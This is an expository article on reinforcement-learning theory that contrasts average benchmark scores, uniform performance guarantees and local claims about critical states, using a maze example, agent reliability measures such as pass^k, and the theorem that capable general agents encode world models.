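# Uniform performance guarantees and the understanding of critical states in learned agents

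## Agents, goals and three kinds of performance claim

A learned agent is a computer program that acts in an environment by a rule it acquired through training. This section distinguishes three kinds of claim about how well such an agent performs. A developer may report an average score over a set of test tasks. A theorist may assume or prove a uniform guarantee, which is a single bound on the agent's failures that holds for every goal in a stated class. An auditor may make a much narrower claim about one situation, for example that the agent accurately estimates what will happen if it takes a certain action there.

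The choice matters because an agent may take thousands of harmless steps and only a handful on which success or safety depends. This raises the question of whether a high average, or a bound over a whole class of goals, shows that the agent understands those few steps. The question in its current form comes from two recent papers. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies what an agent must have learned about its environment if it performs well on a wide range of goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes examining that knowledge one step at a time. Both papers belong to the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting, and a small maze is enough to introduce their shared vocabulary.

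### The maze and the agent

A wall separates the maze's start room from its far room. The wall has a locked door and, further along, a stiff hatch. A key lies on the floor of the start room. Researchers often test agents in a similar maze called DoorKey, where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal square on the other side.

A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. It includes more than the agent's position, because what the agent can do next also depends on where the key is. In the maze, a state consists of the agent's square, the direction it faces (one of four), the key's location (one of the squares or the agent's hand) and whether the door is open. If the maze has 18 squares, there are at most 18 × 4 × 19 × 2 = 2,736 states. An *action* is a move available to the agent, such as "step forward", "turn left", "pick up", "open" or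 "push".

When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s′. We call this step a *transition* and write its probability as P(s′ | s, a), or P for short. The outcome is certain in many states but random in others. For example, *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses a version of DoorKey in which the key drops to a neighbouring square with probability 0.05 after the agent picks it up. If we treat this as a single risk at pickup, the transition from "facing the key" to "key in hand" has probability 0.95, and the states in which the key lies on a neighbouring square share the other 0.05. We assume the hatch is less reliable, so that a push takes the agent through with probability 0.76 and otherwise leaves it where it was.

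The states, actions and transition probabilities make up a *controlled Markov process*. "Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) defines the term as a Markov decision process (the standard model in reinforcement learning) without the reward function. A reward function would fix in advance what counts as doing well, so leaving it out allows one maze to be used for many goals.

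Richens and colleagues also make some standard assumptions: the number of states is finite, the probabilities do not change over time, the agent has at least two actions, and from every state some sequence of actions can lead to every other state. The DoorKey maze that *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes fails the last condition, because the agent cannot close the door once it is open and so cannot return to the states in which it was shut. We therefore let the agent in our maze lock the door again from the start room and crawl through the hatch in both directions.

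A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action, given its goal and what has happened so far. The history matters because the current state does not always determine the right action. If the goal is to walk to the door, return to the starting square and only then pick up the key, the agent will be on the starting square twice in exactly the same state, but the right next move will be different each time. In a Markov policy, the action depends on the current state but not on the earlier history. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same goal and history, while a stochastic policy gives probabilities over actions. Richens and colleagues assume deterministic policies, as do Lu and colleagues. Cifuentes (2026) also treats stochastic policies in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

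### Goals and their depth

Richens and colleagues build every goal out of sub-goals. A sub-goal specifies a condition on the state, the action or both, and whether the agent must meet it now, at the next step or eventually. They write sub-goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

Sub-goals combine in two ways. One is a sequence, in which the agent must achieve them in order, such as holding the key and then opening the door. As soon as the agent meets one sub-goal, the following one applies, and if that one has the time "next", the agent gets only one chance at it. For example, in the sequence "eventually face the key and pick it up, and at the next step have it in hand", an agent that drops the key has failed the goal, even if it could pick the key up again. If the sequence ended in "eventually have it in hand", a second attempt would count.

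Goals can also offer alternatives, and then achieving any one of them is enough. Consider this goal for an agent at its starting square:

- turn left now, eventually face the key and pick it up, have it in hand at the next step, and eventually have the door open; or
- turn right now, eventually face the hatch and push, and be in the far room at the next step.

The first action commits the agent, because after turning left it can no longer satisfy the alternative that begins with a right turn.

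*Goal depth*, written n, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. If a goal has alternatives, its depth is that of the longest one. Here the door alternative has four sub-goals and the hatch alternative has three, so the depth is four. Depth counts sub-goals, not steps, so "eventually reach the far corner" has depth one however many steps it takes.

### The failure rate

Even a perfect agent will sometimes fail in this maze, because the key sometimes drops. A fair measure has to separate bad luck from bad choices, and the *failure rate* δ does so by comparing the agent with the best possible policy for the same goal:

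δ = 1 − (the agent's probability of success) / (the highest probability of success that any policy can reach)

For the goal above, the best policy turns left and succeeds with probability 0.95, assuming that the lock always works. An agent that turns right and then does everything correctly succeeds with probability 0.76, so its failure rate relative to the best policy is 1 − 0.76/0.95 = 0.20. This agent fails in 24 out of 100 attempts, but even the best policy would fail in 5. The other 19 failures are a fifth of the best policy's 95 successes.

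A failure rate of 0 means that the agent does as well as the best policy, and a failure rate of 1 means that it never achieves a goal that some policy can achieve. Because δ is relative, a low value does not imply frequent success. For example, if the goal is to drop the key on each of the first two attempts to pick it up, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 tries, and an agent that matches it has a failure rate of 0. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls the same quantity normalized regret and points out that it is defined only for goals that some policy has a nonzero chance of achieving.

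### Averages, uniform bounds and local statements

These terms make it possible to state exactly what each kind of performance claim covers and what evidence would refute it.

An *average score* is the share of test tasks that the agent solves, each weighted by how often it occurs in the test. The claim is about a distribution of tasks. Suppose a developer reports that the agent solves 96% of the tasks produced by a certain maze generator. A fresh sample from the same generator with a clearly different average would refute this. If the agent solved only 900 of 1,000 new tasks, for example, the result would be almost ten standard errors below the reported figure, too far to be plausibly due to chance. A single failure would not refute the claim, nor would a task that the agent fails every time, because the claim allows for 4% of failures and doesn't specify which tasks they occur on. Nayebi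 averages failure rates in the same way.

A claim can be called a "guarantee" and still belong to this category. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that runs a trained policy on a sample of tasks and then certifies, with high confidence, how likely the policy is to reach a chosen level of performance on the next task from the same distribution. The calculation accounts for the limited number of tasks and of runs on each task. The result is rigorous, but it concerns the proportion of tasks on which the policy reaches that level. It can therefore hold even if the agent never finds the door in some mazes, provided such mazes are rare enough.

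A *uniform guarantee* is a bound on the failure rate that holds for every goal in a stated class. In symbols, for every goal ψ in the class:

P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability with which any policy achieves ψ)

This formula has no weights, so a goal that comes up once in a million tasks counts as much as a common one. The smallest δ for which the guarantee holds is the agent's worst failure rate anywhere in the class.

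One counterexample is enough to refute a uniform guarantee. The critic has to find a goal in the class on which the agent falls short by more than δ allows, and show that the shortfall was avoidable. Any policy that does sufficiently better on the same goal shows this, even if the best possible policy is unknown. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) applies this kind of search to programs that control computer networks. It looks for the scenario with the largest performance gap between the trained controller and a stronger reference, and uses that scenario as the evidence.

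The strength of the guarantee depends on which class of goals it covers. Richens and colleagues use all goals up to a maximum depth n, while Cifuentes defines the bound for any chosen subset of goals. The full class is enormous even in tiny environments. Cifuentes gives an example with five states and two actions, and therefore ten state-action pairs. Any of the 1,024 sets of these pairs can serve as a condition, so with three possible times there are 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 sub-goals. These form more than nine million sequences of length two, and any selection of those sequences, joined by "or", is a goal of depth two.

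A *local statement* concerns one state or one transition. It may be about behaviour, such as "when the agent faces the locked door with the key in hand and its goal is to open it, it chooses 'open'". Engineers already set many safety requirements at this level, and *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for making agents obey constraints that apply state by state. A local statement may also be about knowledge. A *world model*, as Richens and colleagues use the term, is an estimate of an environment's transition probabilities with a limit on its error. A local statement about a world model concerns a single entry, such as "the agent's estimate of the probability that 'pick up' leaves the key in its hand is within 0.02 of the truth". The agent need not store this estimate anywhere. Both Richens and colleagues and Lu and colleagues infer it from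 the agent's choices between alternatives, much as the agent's turn to the left or right in the maze hints at which route it treats as safer.

This claim concerns only the key, so failures at the hatch, the door or the 2,735 other states don't refute it. One can test it by comparing the estimate implied by the agent's choices with the true probability of that one transition. If the estimate is 0.94 and the true value is 0.95, the claim holds. If the gripper were worn and the true value were 0.85, the claim would be false, even if the agent behaved in exactly the same way.

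Lu and colleagues connect local claims to goals by using goals whose best achievable success probability depends on only one transition probability. "Eventually face the key and pick it up, and have it in hand at the next step" is such a goal, because a good policy is sure to reach the key, and success then depends only on the 0.95 probability that the pickup works. A goal that involves choosing between the door and the hatch does not qualify, because the reliability of either route could affect the best achievable success probability.

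### Where the claims come apart

In most states of the maze, a mistake has little effect on the outcome. An agent that takes a wrong turn in the middle of the start room loses only a step or two. A *critical state* is one in which the agent's choice, or its knowledge of what follows, largely decides the outcome. More technical definitions exist. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), for instance, counts a state as critical if acting at random there gives a much worse result than acting optimally.

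Opening the door is the obvious critical step, and the lay summary of *World Models in Pieces* lists it as an example. The action "open" works in only one of the maze's 2,736 states, in which the agent stands in front of the locked door on the near side, facing it and holding the key. Without the hatch, every route from the start room to the far room would go through the door. For an agent that finds the door locked, this state would then also be a *bottleneck state*, one that many or all routes to a goal pass through.

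Suppose two agents take a test of 100 tasks. In 92 tasks the agent must walk to ordinary squares in the start room, in four it must walk to one particular corner, and in four it must open the door. Agent A reaches every square and fetches the key, but it always turns away when it faces the locked door with the key in hand. Agent B opens the door every time but never reaches the corner. Both score 96%. Both also have a worst failure rate of 1 over the goals in the test, since each never achieves one goal that another policy would achieve. Only the local statement about the state in front of the door distinguishes them, because it is false for A and true for B.

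Whether an agent satisfies a uniform guarantee can also depend on the class of goals. Over the class "walk to any square in the start room", agent A satisfies a uniform guarantee with δ = 0. Its failure at the door does not affect this guarantee because no goal in the class requires the door to be open.

Even in a state where the choice matters, a local statement about an agent's behaviour can be true while one about its knowledge is false. At the starting square the best agent turns left, because 0.95 is more than 0.76. An agent that put the chance of keeping hold of the key at only 0.80 would also turn left, provided it had the right figure for the hatch, even though its estimate for the key would be 0.15 too low.

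## What an average score leaves out

In the maze, an agent that never opened the door and an agent that never reached a certain corner both scored 96%. To see how this happens, it helps to write the average score as a sum over states. Suppose the outcome of each test task depends mainly on one state, and sort the tasks by that state. Then:

average score = Σ d(s) × q(s), summed over all states s

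Here d(s) is the share of test tasks that depend on state s, and q(s) is the share of those tasks that the agent solves. The weights d(s) add up to 1. If q(s) changes for one state, the average score changes by that amount multiplied by d(s). A state that decides 2% of the test tasks can therefore move the score by at most two percentage points, even if the agent goes from always succeeding there to always failing. The weight depends on how often the state comes up in the test, not on how much harm a failure there would cause.

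### Two agents with the same score

A larger test has 1,000 tasks, of which 20 pass through the critical state in front of the locked door. Both agents have milder faults this time. Agent A solves 970 of the 980 ordinary tasks but only 8 of the 20 door tasks, while agent B solves 959 ordinary tasks and 19 door tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks solved (of 980) | 970 (99.0%) | 959 (97.9%) |
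| Door tasks solved (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 19 (95%) |
| Score on the test | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Score if half of the tasks in use pass through the door | 69.5% | 96.4% |

The last row assumes that each agent keeps its success rate on each kind of task and only the mix changes. Agent A's overall success rate is then 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.695, so it fails almost one task in three, compared with one in 45 during testing. The agents tie only when 2% of tasks involve the door, as in the test. A is the better choice if the share in use is lower, and B is if it is higher.

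Chance makes the weakness even harder to notice. If an update cut agent B's successes at the door from 19 to 8, its score would fall by 1.1 points. But the difference between the scores on two random samples of 1,000 tasks has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a developer who tested the updated agent on fresh tasks could easily attribute the drop to chance.

The same training procedure can produce such pairs of agents. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use. In several fields, including medical imaging, they trained models that differed only in minor details such as the random seed. The models had nearly equal test scores but performed differently on stress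 tests.

### Repeated attempts and pass^k

Averaging over repeated attempts can hide differences in the same way. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, such as which database to query. These agents often behave differently when given the same task twice, so testers may run each task several times and average the results. Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, while a predictable agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both average 90%, but if they attempt each task eight times, the erratic agent succeeds every time on only about 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), compared with 90% for the predictable agent.

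*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. In contrast, *pass@k*, which researchers use for code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, as unit tests do for computer programs. A customer who asks for a refund gets only one attempt, so the company needs to know whether the agent would handle the request correctly every time.

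For k = 1, both measures equal the average score. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the agent can ever solve, and pass^k falls towards the share it never fails. With eight attempts, the erratic agent has a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%. For the predictable agent, both figures stay at 90%.

To estimate these values, a tester runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, the estimates for that task are:

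pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula gives the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. For example, if an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, 43,758 of the 125,970 possible groups of eight attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 35%.

A simpler formula, (c/n)^k, would give 43%. It tends to be too high because the observed success rate varies by chance, and when that rate is raised to a high power, a lucky result raises the estimate more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each, discusses both this formula and an unbiased estimate.

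*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the estimates based on counting groups require earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. In the maze, an agent that left the door open after its first attempt would make its second attempt easier.

Pass^k is still an average over tasks. If agents A and B each behave the same way on every attempt, both have a pass^k of 97.8% for every k. Repeating tasks distinguishes erratic failures from consistent ones, but doesn't give rare states more weight. This matters because an agent that misunderstands a state may well fail there every time.

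### Erratic and fixed failures in practice

Results from language-model agents show both kinds of failure. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended τ-bench with 97 banking tasks. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents and then make the correct changes to a customer database. The best combination of model and search method, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.52%. No combination had a pass^4 above 13.40% (13 of the 97 tasks).

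This is a steep drop, but it is much smaller than purely erratic failures would produce. If the combination with the highest pass^4 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^4 would have been at most 0.2552⁴, or 0.4%. It must instead have solved some tasks nearly every time and failed many others nearly every time. Trouble finding the documents explains only part of the failures, because the best pass^1 was still only 39.69% when Shi and colleagues gave agents the necessary documents directly.

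Newer models do better. Artificial Analysis, which runs benchmarks independently, lists Qwen3.8 Max first on the banking tasks with 51.3%. A single score like this doesn't show how many of the tasks the model would solve every time.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied repeatability across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. An agent that fails a task every time may be giving a right answer that is marked wrong, so researchers need to check for such errors before treating a consistent failure as a gap in the agent's abilities.

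Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, but outcomes still varied between runs. They measure this with *outcome consistency*, which is (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task the agent always solves or always fails counts as 1, one it solves four times out of five counts as 0.36, and an even split would count as 0. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula in their first version mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the older figures made agents look more erratic than they were.

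Accuracy can improve much more than consistency, as it did between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5% and 0.829. With five runs per task, these consistency values mean that two runs of the same task ended differently about 13% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 11% of the time for GPT-5.5. Most of GPT-5.5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. If it had had a 79.5% chance of success on every task, two runs would have disagreed about 33% of the time.

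Agents with similar average scores can also differ in how much their results vary between runs. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 34.7% accuracy and another with 37.8%. By the same calculation, two runs of the same task disagreed about 19% of the time for the first agent and 30% for the second.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. They acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. The airline results come from just 26 tasks. Outcome consistency has a further drawback for critical states, because consistent failure scores as highly as consistent success. An agent that turns away from the locked door every time gets a perfect 1 on that task.

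Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks. Until agents reach it, they argue, it matters whether an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks, which developers can identify and guard against, or on a different set each time.

The agents themselves give limited help in identifying those tasks. Rabanser and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their overall success rates better than older models' ratings did, but on GAIA the recent models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

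Breaking results down by task type shows more about where agents fail. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, sorts its tasks into tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". The model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of the 48 "go" tasks at least once in three attempts, and 15 of them every time. It solved none of the 18 "divert" tasks in any attempt. If such tasks made up 2% of a test, failing all of them would lower the model's score by two percentage points. Other models have similar gaps. On one tier, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 (the share of tasks solved in all three attempts) of zero, and the highest was 0.111.

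Changing the mix of tasks can also reverse a ranking of real agents, as it did with agents A and B. CAR-bench reports pass^3 separately for "base", "hallucination" and "disambiguation" tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.80, 0.48 and 0.46 on them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.66, 0.60 and 0.36. If all three types count equally, Claude Opus 4.6 leads by 0.58 to 0.54. But if hallucination tasks made up more than half of the work and the other two types shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would lead.

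### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Another way to report reliability is to measure how difficult tasks can get before an agent's success rate falls below a chosen level. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, does this with over a hundred software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates each task's length, defined as the time a human expert takes to complete it, and then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%.

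A model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, can be much longer than its 80% horizon. METR puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon is a little over three hours, according to a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Both figures are rough, and METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Still, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% appears to cut the length of task the model can handle by a factor of about five.

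A model with a 50% success rate can solve some tasks every time and others never. METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human that long. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As the number of attempts grows, the share of these tasks it solves every time (pass^k) would therefore fall towards a third, and the share it solves at least once (pass@k) would rise towards two thirds.

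METR does not report a 99% horizon, although many safety-related uses would need at least that level of reliability. It says an accurate figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same. This prediction is about growth rates, so an agent's 99% horizon could still be very short today.

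These figures show that agents are unreliable on long tasks, but not where the errors occur. An agent with a small risk of error at every step would do worse on longer tasks. So would an agent that errs only in one kind of critical state, if longer tasks contain that state more often. The two agents could have identical curves and horizons, yet more training on the critical state would fix the second agent and do little for the first. Researchers have to trace failed runs back to individual steps to tell the two apart.

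### When an average is good enough

Averages are still useful because they can rank agents with relatively few trials. Running each agent once through 100 tasks is usually enough to distinguish one that solves 80% of them from one that solves 60%. Agent A's 40% success rate at the door is less precise, since it comes from only 20 tasks and has a standard error of 11 points. Rarer failures take even more trials to measure.

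The accuracy rankings also give some information about reliability. Princeton's tracker gives each agent an overall reliability score that combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and how well the agent's confidence matches its results. The six agents with the highest reliability scores are also the six most accurate.

An average predicts performance well if use resembles the test, and the formula at the start of this section makes this condition precise. Let u(s) be the share of tasks in use that depend on state s. If the agent's success rate in each state stays the same, then:

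score in use − score on the test = Σ (u(s) − d(s)) × q(s)

This difference is zero if the mix of states is the same in use as in the test. It is also zero if the agent is equally good in every state, because the changes in weight, u(s) − d(s), add up to zero. In general, it is at most the share of weight that moves between states multiplied by the gap between the agent's best and worst success rates.

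In the two-agent example, 48% of the weight moves from ordinary tasks to the door. Agent A's success rates on the two kinds of task are 59 points apart, so its score falls by 0.48 × 59 = 28 points. Agent B's are 3 points apart, so its score falls by only 1.4. The test score of 97.8% is a good forecast for agent B and a poor one for agent A, but a developer can't tell from the score alone which agent they have.

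The mix can change for ordinary reasons, such as when a company gives the agent a new kind of work. An attacker who discovers agent A's weakness can also change the mix deliberately by sending the agent to the door every time, which would reduce its success rate to 40%.

Success rates within a state can also change if the gripper wears out or users phrase their requests differently. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording the instructions markedly reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA.

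Even a perfect forecast of the success rate can mislead if some failures are much worse than others. An accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because including them would make an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time look almost as good as one that is always safe.

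## Uniform guarantees and what they imply about an agent's knowledge

Unlike an average score, a uniform guarantee applies equally to rare and common goals. Richens and colleagues require that, for every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy can reach. With δ = 0.05 and n = 101, the agent must achieve at least 95% of the best possible success rate on every sequence of up to 101 sub-goals, and on every choice between such sequences.

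This looks like proof that the agent understands its environment. The class includes goals that nobody would set in practice, such as dropping the key on exactly three pickups out of seven. An agent that chooses well between any two of these goals would seem to need to know how likely each is to be achieved. Richens and colleagues formalized this intuition by proving that if an agent satisfies the guarantee, its choices determine an estimate of every transition probability in the environment, with a bound on the error.

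Similar claims have a long history. Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem" is often taken to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows much less. Under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must act deterministically, but so does a controller that takes the same action in every state, and it would be odd to call that a model. Work going back to the statistician Leonard Savage shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it held certain beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent performs well, and they compare the estimate with the real environment.

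### How choices reveal a probability

The hatch in the maze shows how the proof works. A push takes the agent through with probability P = 0.76, and an auditor wants to know what the agent's choices imply about this number. The auditor sets a *probe goal*, an artificial goal with two alternatives:

- turn left now, then push the hatch ten times and get through at most seven times; or
- turn right now, then push the hatch ten times and get through more than seven times.

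The agent returns to the hatch after each push. The pushing is the same in both alternatives, so the first turn only commits the agent to a bet on the outcome. Each trial adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the hatch and pushing, and one for the result at the next step. With the first turn included, ten trials give a depth of 21, and a probe goal with m trials has depth n = 2m + 1.

The next step is to find the highest achievable success probability for each bet. A good policy always gets back to the hatch eventually, because every state in the maze is reachable from every other and the goal sets no time limit. No way of returning improves its odds. To prove this, Richens and colleagues imagine an extra action that takes the agent straight back to the state under test. Adding an action cannot lower the highest achievable success probability, but even with this one, each trial still succeeds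 with probability P.

The number of successes, X, therefore follows a binomial distribution. If Pr stands for the probability of an event and C(m, r) for the number of ways to choose r trials out of m, then:

Pr(X = r) = C(m, r) × P^r × (1 − P)^(m − r)

The auditor now repeats the question with different cut-offs, replacing "seven" with other values of k.

| Cut-off k | Best chance of at most k successes | Best chance of more than k successes | Better first move |
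|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | right |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.56 | right |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.27 | left |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.06 | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 8, the median number of successes. Its choice at k = 7 is correct only if P is above about 0.74, and its choice at k = 8 only if P is below about 0.84. Dividing the switching point by the number of trials gives an estimate for P of 8/10 = 0.80. When δ is small, Richens and colleagues subtract half a step, which gives 0.75. The auditor can get these estimates from the agent's first turn alone, without watching it push the hatch.

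Other probe goals also work. Lu and colleagues let the agent choose between "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1 successes", and the second is more likely whenever P is above (r + 1)/(m + 1).

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but the guarantee limits how wrong it can be. At k = 7, an agent that turned left would succeed with probability 0.44 instead of 0.56, a failure rate of 0.20. A guarantee with δ = 0.05 rules this out, while one with δ = 0.25 would allow the agent to switch at either 7 or 8.

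To state this in general, let k\* be a cut-off at which the agent bets on "at most k\*" after betting on "more than" at the cut-off just below. The guarantee then implies two inequalities:

Pr(X ≤ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ) × Pr(X > k\*)

Pr(X ≥ k\*) ≥ (1 − δ) × Pr(X < k\*)

The two probabilities in each line add up to 1, so Pr(X ≤ k\*) and Pr(X ≥ k\*) must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). If δ = 0, this bound is one half, so k\* is a median. If δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.487, and k\* must still be close to the middle of the distribution.

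The last step uses a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean. The mean number of successes is mP, and the inequality implies that k\* differs from it by at most √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)). Dividing by m and substituting m = (n − 1)/2 gives the error bound in Theorem 1, where P̂ is the estimate:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5, a depth of n = 101 and a failure rate of δ = 0.05, the bound is √(0.5/95), or about 0.073. An estimate of this probability from the agent's choices would fall between 0.427 and 0.573. Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks faster when δ is small and n is large, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

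Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 is guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if that guarantee holds for every goal up to depth 951, the bound is again 0.073. Even poor performance on very long goals therefore requires fairly accurate knowledge.

### What the theorem establishes

The proof uses only a small part of the guarantee. For each transition, the agent has to perform well on one probe goal per cut-off, so 50 trials require about 50 goals rather than the whole class of goals of depth 101. The auditor can find the switching point with about six of these goals by repeatedly halving the range of cut-offs. However, each probe goal is extremely long when written out in full, because it lists every possible sequence of success and failure under one of two alternatives. With 50 trials there are 2⁵⁰ such sequences, more than a thousand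 trillion.

The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside, so it applies equally to an agent that plans with an explicit simulator and to one trained purely by trial and error. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be trained for a wide range of long tasks without learning how the environment behaves, so there is no "model-free" route to general competence. *General agents need world models*, a conference poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues on the same result, shortens this to "Agents = World models".

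The equation goes further than the theorem, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one, for example to plan. An auditor with access to the policy could work out that the hatch opens 76% of the time, but the agent might contain nothing that resembles this number.

The method can also underestimate what an agent knows. An agent that knows the maze accurately but has a faulty planner might bet badly and violate the guarantee, and the theorem would then give no useful bound. Richens and colleagues discuss a variant for such cases, in which the agent performs well when judged by its own world model instead of the real environment. The same questions then recover that model, whether or not it is accurate.

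### Rare hazards

Suppose the door's lock now jams one time in 100 when the agent opens it. The agent can free a jammed lock, so every state remains reachable. For this transition, P = 0.01. With the same depth and failure rate as before, the bound is √(0.0198/95), or about 0.014.

This error bound is smaller than the 0.073 for an even chance, but larger than P itself. An estimate of zero would be off by only 0.01, well within the bound, so Theorem 1 doesn't rule out an agent that treats a 1-in-100 hazard as impossible.

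| True probability P | Error bound (n = 101, δ = 0.05) | Bound as a share of P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.073 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 0.032 | 63% |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 144% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 459% |

At this depth and failure rate, the bound allows an estimate of zero for every transition with a probability below about 2%. Longer goals tighten the bound only slowly. Guaranteeing an estimate within a tenth of the true value for the 1-in-100 jam would require goals with a depth of about 20,800 and more than 10,000 openings of the door.

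Richens and colleagues note that the error relative to a transition's probability P can become very large when P is small. They conclude that for any failure rate above zero, or any finite depth, there can be low-probability transitions that the agent does not have to learn. They find this intuitive, since an agent with limited abilities can manage with a sparse world model that covers the more common transitions.

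The calculation alone doesn't prove that an agent could satisfy the guarantee while ignoring jams, because an error bound is an upper limit and may be looser than necessary. To find out whether one could, one has to look at the goals themselves.

Such an agent exists for the probe goals about the jam. With 50 trials, the chance of no jams is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so even an agent that knows the exact risk should bet on "at most zero jams", and on "at most" for every higher cut-off. An agent that believes jams never happen would make the same bets, and if it can free the lock after an unexpected jam, it would have a failure rate of 0 on these goals. The auditor would estimate P as zero for both agents. The bet on no jams violates a guarantee with δ = 0.05 only with 72 trials or more, which requires a depth of at least 145. The formula in Theorem 1 is looser and allows an estimate of zero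 until the depth reaches 211.

The full guarantee covers many other goals, though, and some of them expose the error much sooner. Picking up the key succeeds with probability 0.95, which makes it a useful yardstick:

- turn left now, then open the door 11 times without a jam; or
- turn right now, then pick up the key once without dropping it.

An agent that ignores jams would turn left, because it expects certain success there. Its real chance is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895, compared with 0.95 for the key, so its failure rate is 5.8%. This exceeds δ = 0.05 on a goal with a depth of only 23. In this maze, an agent that knows how reliable the key is but plans as if the lock never jams therefore can't satisfy the full guarantee at depth 101. Theorem 1 doesn't establish this because its proof compares each transition only with itself. A general proof has to work this way, since another environment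 might not contain a suitable transition for comparison.

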